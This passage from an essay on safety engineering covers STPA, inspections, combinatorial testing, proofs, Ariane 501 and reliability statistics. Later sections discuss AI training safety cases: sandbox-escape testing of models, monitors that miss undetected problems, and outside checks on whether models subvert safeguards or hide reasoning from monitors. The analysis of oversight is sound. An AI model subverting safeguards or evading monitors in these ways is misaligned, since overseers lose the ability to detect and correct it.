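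Other reviewers disagree about how large STPA's advantage is. Teikari compared four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT and reported that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that the traditional methods missed. But in 2019 Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision avoidance system for cars and concluded that the two gave similar results.

Google has published the most about using STPA on ordinary commercial software. Falzone and Treynor Sloss use a 2021 outage as their main example. A program called the "rightsizer" monitors how much computing capacity each service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The engineers had taken great care over the program's calculations but had paid less attention to the usage figures it received, which came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic. In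 this case, the figure for a critical service was far too low, and the rightsizer calculated a smaller quota, as designed.

Google delayed such reductions for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received notice that one was pending. The system stayed in a hazardous state until the reduction took effect and caused a major outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers often understand the feedback path less well than the control path, and that STPA has since revealed similar problems in many other Google systems. Their explanation of the outage is persuasive, but they chose the example already knowing that the outage had happened.

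The figures from Google are promising but imprecise. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. If each engineer worked half-time, the pilot took about five person-months. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say later analyses each took weeks of engineer time, and report hundreds of scenarios across some of the company's most complex systems. They don't say how many of these an ordinary design review would have caught, or how many would never have caused an outage.

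STPA can also be done on a smaller scale. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and a programme owner spent about 50 hours over four months analysing a programme that curates training material on generative AI. They called the result accurate but not exhaustive. Teaching the method may be harder than funding it. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, mainly because participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, its engineers discuss adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, so the full method may take more resources than Google's figures suggest.

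The evidence has three weaknesses. First, it covers few systems, and most comparisons cover only one. Second, many of the evaluators also teach or promote STPA. John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, is also the first author of *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), which the FAA published. Third, nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to score the methods against. If one team reports 300 scenarios and another reports 100, the first may have found more, or it may have split each scenario into three. A fairer test would give separate teams the same number of hours to analyze the same system, without telling them about an accident it had already had. Even that test would measure only how well each method finds defects that have already come to light.

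### Learned components

Older hazard analysis methods need a description of what each part should do, but the only such description for a learned component is its training data, which is incomplete. The National Academies mention a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An FMEA would struggle to describe this defect because no part had failed. HAZOP would do little better, because no guide word would lead the team to consider a dog in snow.

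Engineers also can't analyse a neural network part by part, as they can an infusion pump. Its behaviour depends on the combined effect of millions of numbers, and engineers usually can't identify which ones it uses to recognise a bear. Even if they could, retraining on new data might change them all. A developer who retrains a model to fix one behaviour therefore has to check whether others have changed, whereas an engineer who replaces a worn relay can keep the rest of the analysis.

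Adding a second learned component as a safeguard doesn't necessarily help. For example, an automatic driving system that may operate only on motorways in clear weather needs a way to tell when it has left those conditions. If it uses a camera and a learned classifier to recognise fog, this safeguard will make errors of its own. The National Academies also want each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Such detectors are hard to build because once engineers have collected examples of an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train the system on them, which makes the object familiar. The engineers have to assume that the novelties they know about resemble future ones, and they can't check this before release.

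The National Academies regard scenario-driven development as one promising approach. Engineers divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway in rain. For each scenario, they decide how accurate the system must be and how much training data it needs. A separate team writes its own requirements for test data, so that the developers' oversights don't carry over into the tests.

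Scenarios matter because an average error rate can hide a dangerous weakness. If a vision system makes errors in 0.1% of motorway scenes and 10% of scenes at school crossings, and crossings make up 1% of all scenes, its average error rate is about 0.2%. Ordinary training would reward a developer for improving the motorway figure. The scenario-driven approach also requires the developer to meet a strict target at the crossings. The National Academies conclude that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them underweight rare events.

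The car industry's standard for similar problems is ISO 21448, from 2022. It covers hazards that arise when the equipment works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, as when low sun dazzles a camera. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to steer itself. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones with varied tests and driving on real roads, and they keep looking after release.

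Both approaches depend on a catalogue of scenarios that covers most of what the system will encounter. Such a catalogue is hard to compile even for driving on public roads, and the range of situations a general-purpose language model may face is much less limited. A user can type anything, and the same model may write a poem for one user and run commands on a company's servers for another.

### A model-release decision

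Mylius argues that STPA suits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) because analysts can use it without knowing how the model works inside. Analysts treat the model as one element of a larger system that also includes input filters, monitors, evaluators and managers. He found that frontier developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

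A fictional company is deciding whether to release a new language model. The hazard is that the public has access to a model with a dangerous behaviour that no safeguard contains. A training team modifies the model, an evaluation team tests it, and a release committee decides who may use it. After release, a monitoring team looks for misuse and can ask the committee to restrict or withdraw the model.

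| Type | Unsafe control action by the release committee |
|---|---|
| Not given | Does not withdraw the model after evidence of serious harm |
| Given | Approves a model that differs from the one the evaluators tested |
| Wrong time or order | Approves release before the evaluators have finished |
| Wrong duration | Ends a period of restricted access before enough people have used the model to reveal its problems |

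The committee could approve the wrong model if the model changes after the evaluators test it. The evaluators might test a version on Monday and find it safe. On Wednesday the training team adjusts the model because it refuses too many harmless requests, and the adjustment also weakens its refusal of harmful ones. The evaluators' report identifies the model only by its product name, which hasn't changed, so on Friday the committee reads an accurate report about Monday's version and approves the release of Wednesday's. An FMEA of the company's test software wouldn't reveal this problem, because every test gave a correct result. The company could prevent it by putting a digital fingerprint of the tested model in the report and blocking the release of any model with a different fingerprint.

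Withdrawing a model deserves the same attention. In slides for a conference of reliability engineers, Klein (2025) asks the audience why somebody would *not* return a faulty service to its previous version. For a language model, there are possible reasons in each of the four places where analysts look for causes: feedback, the controller, the path of the command and the process itself. Customers may report harm to a support desk that doesn't pass the reports on. The monitoring team may lack the authority to act at a weekend. The committee may order a withdrawal after the company has given the old model's servers to another project. Or the old model may have the same defect.

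Mylius's own demonstration, which he presents as an illustration, concerns a different threat. He started with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that other researchers had sketched for the same threat. Using STPA, he found human, organisational and technical causes that the sketch did not address. However, those researchers did not intend the sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes, so his analysis is good evidence for using some systematic method but weaker evidence for choosing STPA.

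### Costs, objections and probabilities

Mylius suggests that developers who find STPA too slow, expensive or bureaucratic in the race to release models can start with the hazard that worries them most and ignore unsafe actions that don't lead to it. They would still need a detailed diagram of the control structure, but they could reuse much of it for the next model. After an incident, investigators could use the same diagram in CAST, a related method for finding why the controls failed. Mylius also expects language models to take over part of the work, because STPA divides it into small questions whose answers a person can check. Researchers he cites regard the use of language models in safety arguments as experimental for now. A model that helps to analyse its own release may also miss weaknesses it shares with the model under review.

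Another objection is that few people at AI companies know the method. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. Given Google's experience with its workshop, a machine-learning engineer without that background would probably need longer.

STPA also relies on judgement, and some developers would prefer a number. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants, provides one by estimating the chance of each step leading to an accident and combining the results. For the language model, suppose the evaluators and the team monitoring it in use each have a 1 in 10 chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If the two chances are independent, both teams will miss it 1 time in 100. But if both teams work from the same list of known misuses, they will both miss a behaviour that isn't on the list, and the true figure could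 be close to 1 in 10. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves to support their estimates. Mylius argues that for frontier AI, where data are sparse and the harm may have no precedent, expert judgement may be the most appropriate basis.

The two approaches can still complement each other, as they do in the nuclear industry. An STPA of the release decision would show that both teams use the same list, which anyone calculating a probability needs to know.

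Mylius recommends that companies with no structured method begin with a pilot. One or two people would take a single threat, draw the control structure with help from people who know the system, and compare the scenarios they find with the company's existing list of hazards. They would record their hours and the severity of anything new. If a second team also spent the same number of hours on the same threat using the company's existing methods, the company could tell how much of the gain came from STPA and how much from the extra attention.

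## Design review, proof and tests aimed at rare faults

A hazard analysis gives engineers a list of dangerous states to prevent. They then have to check that the design and code prevent them, and testing in normal use is a slow way to do that. Suppose the infusion pump's software counts time in milliseconds and stores the count in 32 bits. After 49.7 days without a restart, the count reaches its maximum and returns to zero. If a nurse paused the pump just before that, the software may badly miscalculate the length of the pause and try to make up a dose the patient never missed. Nurses switch most pumps off long before the fiftieth day, so the defect could stay hidden for years. But a colleague reading the code might find it in a minute by asking how large the count can get, and a tester could trigger it by setting the count just below its maximum.

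### Formal inspection

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described formal inspections in 1976. About four people examine one piece of a design or program: its designer, its programmer, a tester and a moderator, who preferably comes from another project.

The designer first explains the piece to the others. Each of them then studies it alone, with a checklist of the errors that earlier inspections found most often. For the pump's clock, a useful entry would be "What is the largest value this variable can reach?" At the meeting, one person paraphrases the material bit by bit while the others look for errors, and the moderator logs each defect with its type and severity. The team doesn't discuss repairs, because that would take time away from finding defects. The author then corrects the defects, and the moderator checks the corrections. If the author reworked more than 5% of the material,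 the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan limited meetings to two hours because people stop noticing errors when they are tired. At roughly 100 lines an hour, a program of 20,000 lines needs 200 hours of meetings, or 800 person-hours for a team of four, plus preparation. Few teams have time to inspect a whole product this way, so it makes sense to start with the code that the hazard analysis has linked to a severe hazard.

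In one of Fagan's trials, inspections found 82% of the errors that anyone found during development. Boehm and Basili, who surveyed the evidence in 2001, gave a range of 31% to 93% for peer reviews, with a median of about 60%. These figures are probably too high, because nobody can count the defects that are still latent. If inspectors find 60 defects, testers and users later find 40, and another 50 remain in the product, the detection rate appears to be 60% but is really 40%.

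Two reviewers can estimate how many defects remain by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If she also found half of all defects, the total is 30. Together they have found 25, so five remain. The estimate is too low if some defects are hard for everybody to see.

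### Why reviewers should be independent

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in programs that separate teams write for the same task, in the hope that one version will work when another fails. Experiments showed that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. The teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

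The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose 80% of a product's defects are easy for a programmer to spot and 20% are hard. A programmer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Two such programmers working separately would together miss 64% of the hard defects and 13% of all defects, compared with 4% of all defects if their misses were independent.

The second reviewer could instead be a nurse who misses half of the defects that programmers find easy but only 20% of the ones they find hard, because the hard ones involve what happens on a ward. On her own she misses 44% of all defects, far more than the programmer does, but together they miss only about 5%. A reviewer with different knowledge can be more useful than a second expert of the same kind.

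Reviewers also need to be independent of the project and its pressures. The designer of the infusion pump tends to read what he meant to write instead of what he wrote, and a colleague whose bonus depends on the delivery date has a reason not to search thoroughly for faults.

### Stress testing and fault injection

Ordinary tests leave much of a program's code unexecuted, and even automatic tools have trouble reaching it. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* cites a study of a tool designed to force a program down paths that earlier tests had missed. On one component, the tool reached only 43% of the code blocks and 36% of the branches.

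In stress testing, engineers put the software under extreme conditions, such as filling the pump's memory, triggering every alarm at once, or starting the clock a minute before its count runs out. Littlewood and Strigini consider this mainly an aid to debugging. A program that handles a thousand simultaneous alarms may still fail when two occur in an unusual order.

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and watch how the system responds. On the infusion pump, they could unplug the flow sensor, flip a bit in the memory or short the motor driver. If they froze the processor while the motor was running, they would discover in an afternoon that the cut-off shares that processor and so can't stop the motor. Normal use would reveal this only once in 10 million hours.

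Fault injection does not measure how often the processor will freeze in service. It also covers only the faults on the engineers' list. Unplugging the flow sensor, for example, would not reveal the danger of an intermittent short in its wire.

### Combinatorial testing

Some defects cause a failure only when several conditions occur together. Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied medical devices that manufacturers had recalled over a 15-year period because of software faults. One ventilator could fail when the altitude setting was zero and the total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute, but not under either condition alone.

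Wallace and Kuhn found enough detail in 109 of the recalls to count the conditions needed to cause the failure. Only three of these recalls involved more than two conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared these results with fault records from other kinds of software. The table shows the share of failures that each number of conditions was enough to cause.

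| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| Up to two | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| Up to three | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| Up to four | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Up to six | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who tries every pair of conditions could therefore trigger most of these failures without trying every combination. Suppose the infusion pump has four settings with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to cover every pair:

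| Test | Power | Rate | Patient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mains | Low | Adult | Fresh |
| 2 | Mains | Medium | Child | After pause |
| 3 | Mains | High | Newborn | After alarm |
| 4 | Full battery | Low | Child | After alarm |
| 5 | Full battery | Medium | Newborn | Fresh |
| 6 | Full battery | High | Adult | After pause |
| 7 | Weak battery | Low | Newborn | After pause |
| 8 | Weak battery | Medium | Adult | After alarm |
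| 9 | Weak battery | High | Child | Fresh |

Any two values from different columns appear together in exactly one row. If the pump fails whenever it restarts after a pause on a weak battery, test 7 will trigger the failure. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. Forty conditions that can each be on or off have about a trillion combinations, but nine well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

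The nine tests of the infusion pump cover only a third of the possible triples, so they would probably miss a defect that appears only when three conditions occur together. Covering every triple takes at least 27 tests. The tester also has to choose the right values. On the ventilator, a tester using flows of 5, 10 and 20 litres a minute would have missed the fault below 2.2 litres a minute, even after covering every pair of the chosen values.

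The recall data may also make software defects look simpler than they are. They include only failures that somebody noticed, reported and explained, and a failure that needs five conditions is less likely to be included. Wallace and Kuhn's results are a good reason to test all pairs, but they can't show that few complicated defects remain.

### Language models as defect hunters

Language models can now read code and look for defects much as an inspector does. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Tests can run a faulty line without exposing the fault if they never use the values that trigger it.

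Human reviewers working for Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But outsiders could check very few of the flaws, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them when Anthropic published the figure.

Mozilla's experience with an earlier Anthropic model is better evidence because Firefox's own developers judged the results. Anthropic sent them 112 reports. The developers classed 22 as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them highly severe, and most of the rest were lesser bugs that they fixed.

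Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for bug reports in January 2026, after a flood of submissions that people had written with AI. The share of submissions that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to under 5%. Firefox probably had better results largely because the reports it received came with small test files that reproduced the fault, whereas many people who wrote to curl had not checked their model's output.

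A crash is also easy to recognise. If a model runs a test file and Firefox crashes, the crash itself shows that there is a fault. The infusion pump's program would run perfectly even when a patient got a double dose, so to find that defect a model would need the information that nurses also give the drug by syringe.

### What a proof establishes

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, whereas a test covers only one. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish proving that a design has some property from proving that the finished program agrees with its specification. An example of the first is a proof that the pump's software never signals the motor to run while the door sensor reads "open". Either kind of proof holds for every sequence of keystrokes and every value of the clock, including those nobody would think to test.

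Littlewood and Strigini name two limits. First, a proof can contain errors, whether a person or a program produced it. An engineer who finds such an error learns nothing about how often the product will fail, because the software might still be perfect or might fail every day.

Second, a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. The proof about the pump's door concerns the sensor's signal, so if the sensor sticks at "closed", the motor can run with the door open even though the proof is correct. Better proof techniques can reduce the number of errors, but they don't remove this gap. Bridge builders allow for a similar gap by making everything stronger than their calculations require, but software has no obvious equivalent of that extra strength.

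Jackson gives the example of the Airbus A320, whose designers wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. The software therefore allowed it only when the wheels were turning. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and aquaplaned, so its wheels didn't turn. The software blocked reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A proof that the software met this requirement would have succeeded. Jackson argues that if the designers had written the requirement in terms of being on the ground, somebody might have questioned whether turning wheels were a reliable sign of that.

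In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where proofs had yet done so. Later results are more encouraging. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, with millions of random programs and found more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct. The tests found no errors in the parts that the proof covered. One of the few bugs elsewhere in CompCert came from the formal description of the processor, which left out the limit on the size of a 16-bit number.

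### Ariane 501

A 16-bit integer overflow also led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and motion. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed well below that. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the value exceeded the maximum and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then processed a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles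 to their limits.

The routine served no purpose by then. It aligned the system before launch, and on Ariane 4 the engineers had let it run for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow. They protected only four, to limit the load on the processor, because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. That was true of Ariane 4. The project's partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used the trajectory to check the three unprotected variables.

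Tests could easily have caught the mistake, because the new rocket's normal flight path was enough to expose it, without any rare combination of conditions. But the supplier didn't test the unit with that flight path, and in simulations of the whole rocket the engineers used a simulated unit, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. When the investigators later ran the software with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way.

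The board recommended that future reviews include people from outside the project, and that reviewers judge the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that somebody had done the checks. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concluded more broadly from the accident that a component can be dependable in one system and not in another. A proof might have helped indirectly. To prove that the conversion could never overflow, an engineer would have had to write down the largest possible horizontal velocity, which a reviewer could have compared with Ariane 5's trajectory.

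### Safety cases

Engineers write a safety case partly to bring such assumptions into the open. They state what they claim about the system and support each claim with evidence. The National Research Council committee recommended combining tests with analysis, because tests alone rarely prove a claim about software. Part of a safety case for the infusion pump's cut-off might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
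|---|---|---|
| The software orders a stop when the measured flow is too high | Proof | The sensor measures the flow correctly |
| The relay then cuts the motor's power | Fault injection | Every pump has the same type of relay |
| A failed relay stays hidden for at most 100 hours | Maintenance plan | Technicians follow the plan |
| The hospital has the software that the engineers analysed | Digital fingerprint | Nobody changes the software later |

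Jackson wants an independent certifier to be able to check the case without expert knowledge of the product. The case must also leave no gaps for the certifier to fill, and its reasoning must be sound. For example, it should not assume without support that two parts fail independently. If the developer can't justify an assumption, the case should name who is responsible for it. The committee adds that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it.

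A safety case can mislead when its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

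Writers of safety cases may also put too much weight on a good development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Adding a long test without failures increases confidence, but not dramatically, and a safety case built from many pieces of weak evidence can easily look more convincing than it is.

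### Safety cases for AI training

Researchers have been adapting safety cases to AI for several years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early example, proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", but that context is hard to specify for a general-purpose model.

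OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. The company wants to require structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring new and complex behaviour.

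The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers would review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps and keep records that nobody can alter. If a monitor raises a priority alert, the system can page an engineer and pause the run. This resembles the infusion pump's cut-off and has a similar weakness, because it can stop only problems that the monitor detects.

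*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes the review. After the training team completes its case, another employee looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

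The compulsory dissent is a sensible answer to the complacency that Haddon-Cave found, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement, but that following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, an objection that applies to fault trees too.

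By November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The company also has its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. Like fault injection, this tests whether a safeguard holds under attack.

OpenAI also brought in four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is to spend four months assessing four claims. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them: training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, strong tests don't elicit subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are explicit enough for an outsider to check, but they aren't independent. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, the absence of known attempts is much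 weaker evidence that there were none.

Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

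## What failure-free testing can show about rare failures

Suppose a technician triggers the infusion pump's cut-off 1,000 times and it works every time. The cut-off may be perfect, or it may fail once in 5,000 demands and happen not to have failed during the test. The technician can't tell which, but can calculate the failure rate above which 1,000 straight successes would be implausible.

### The rule of three

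If the cut-off fails with probability p on each demand, independently of earlier demands, its chance of surviving n demands is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 100, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 1,000 demands, so a clean run practically rules that out. With p at 1 in 1,000, it would survive 37% of the time. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would give the product less than a 5% chance of passing. The borderline value satisfies:

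(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Setting this to 0.05 makes np equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n demands without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If a product runs continuously, n is the number of hours it has run, and p is the failure rate per hour.

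*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists how much failure-free operation each level of reliability requires. The table gives some of its figures, and the last row extends the rule to aviation's target for catastrophic failures.

| Claim | Clean record for 95% confidence | For 99% |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
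| At most 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| At most 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours |
| At most 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours |
| At most 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours |

These are minimums. If the product fails once during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the tester needs over 50% more exposure to make the same claim.

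Testing the infusion pump for 10,000 hours without a failure would put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 hours on its failure rate. The software error that freezes its processor once in 10 million hours is 3,000 times rarer than that. Similarly, if a language model gives a million harmless responses in testing, its rate of harmful responses could still be as high as three in a million, or 300 a day if it gives 100 million responses a day. This is why some researchers try to forecast rare failures from more common behaviour.

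Nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make a program fail or when they will arrive, and the probability of failure describes that uncertainty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give this answer in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) to engineers who object that software doesn't fail at random. They accept that a program that fails on some input will always fail on it.

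### Even odds of another thousand hours

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a product with a clean record is likely to go on working. They imagined an observer with no prior knowledge, to whom every failure rate at first seems equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer gives each possible rate a weight equal to its chance of surviving the test. Averaged over those weights, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

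t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore put the chance of another 1,000 at 50%. The chance of another 100 is 91%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion such hours. This agrees with the rule of three, because the observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀.

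Engineers usually have some belief about a system's reliability before they test it, and the formula can include that belief. In the simplest version, a favourable belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free testing, so b + t₀ replaces t₀. Suppose an engineer wants a 50% chance that the system will run another million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The engineer then has to start with a belief equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing. The test supplies only a thousandth of the million hours needed, and the engineer has to justify the rest in some other way.

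### A hundred thousand years of testing

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long it would take to test an aircraft computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With ten copies, which Butler and Finelli considered about the most that anyone could usually afford, the wait would be 114,155 years. Even with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years, and one failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

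A developer can try to do better by fixing each bug that testing reveals and extrapolating from the improvement, a method statisticians call reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to about 1 in 1,300 as the programmers removed six bugs. For a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second, however, the target is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs.

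If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Finding the last bug in each of the other five programs in the experiment would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every repair works and that a trend measured on frequent failures still holds for extremely rare ones.

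The last bugs take so long because many faults are extremely rare. The once-in-5,000-years faults mentioned earlier come from data on IBM systems that E. N. Adams published in 1984. Removing one of them prevents an average of only 0.0002 failures a year. If one repair in 100 introduces a new fault that causes one failure a year, each repair adds an average of 0.01 failures a year, so the program gets worse. Littlewood and Strigini, citing Adams, report that some large systems reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

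### Why redundant versions fail together

Programmers who write separate versions of the same program share blind spots, as reviewers do. Shared blind spots matter when a system runs three versions and acts on the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Testers could support the one-in-a-million figure for each version with a few million trials. But if the failures are not independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

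In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

A few hard inputs are enough to cause this. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, independently of the others, and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. There is a 25% chance that two versions both fail on a given hard input, so they fail together on 1 input in 4,000. That is a thousand times as often as the 1 in 4 million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

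Testers can't rule out such dependence in very reliable software. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in a century of testing. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Redundancy still helps. In a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's data, Les Hatton estimated that a vote among three versions was on average five to nine times as reliable as a single version.

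### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Unlike most software, driverless cars have a human benchmark. In the United States in 2013, traffic accidents killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers.

If the cars never killed anyone, the rule of three gives a required test distance of 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

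Estimating the actual fatality rate takes much longer, because the cars have to be in enough fatal accidents to give a reliable count. Random variation in a count is about the square root of the count, so the relative error shrinks slowly as deaths accumulate. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would have to cover 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

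| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no worse than the human rate, if none occur? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Are cars that are 20% safer really safer? | 11 billion | 161 million |

The safer a car is, the longer its safety takes to measure, because there are fewer deaths to count. The human benchmark can also change during a long trial. The American fatality rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched human drivers at the start might be less safe than they were by the end. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone.

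### What 271 million driverless miles support

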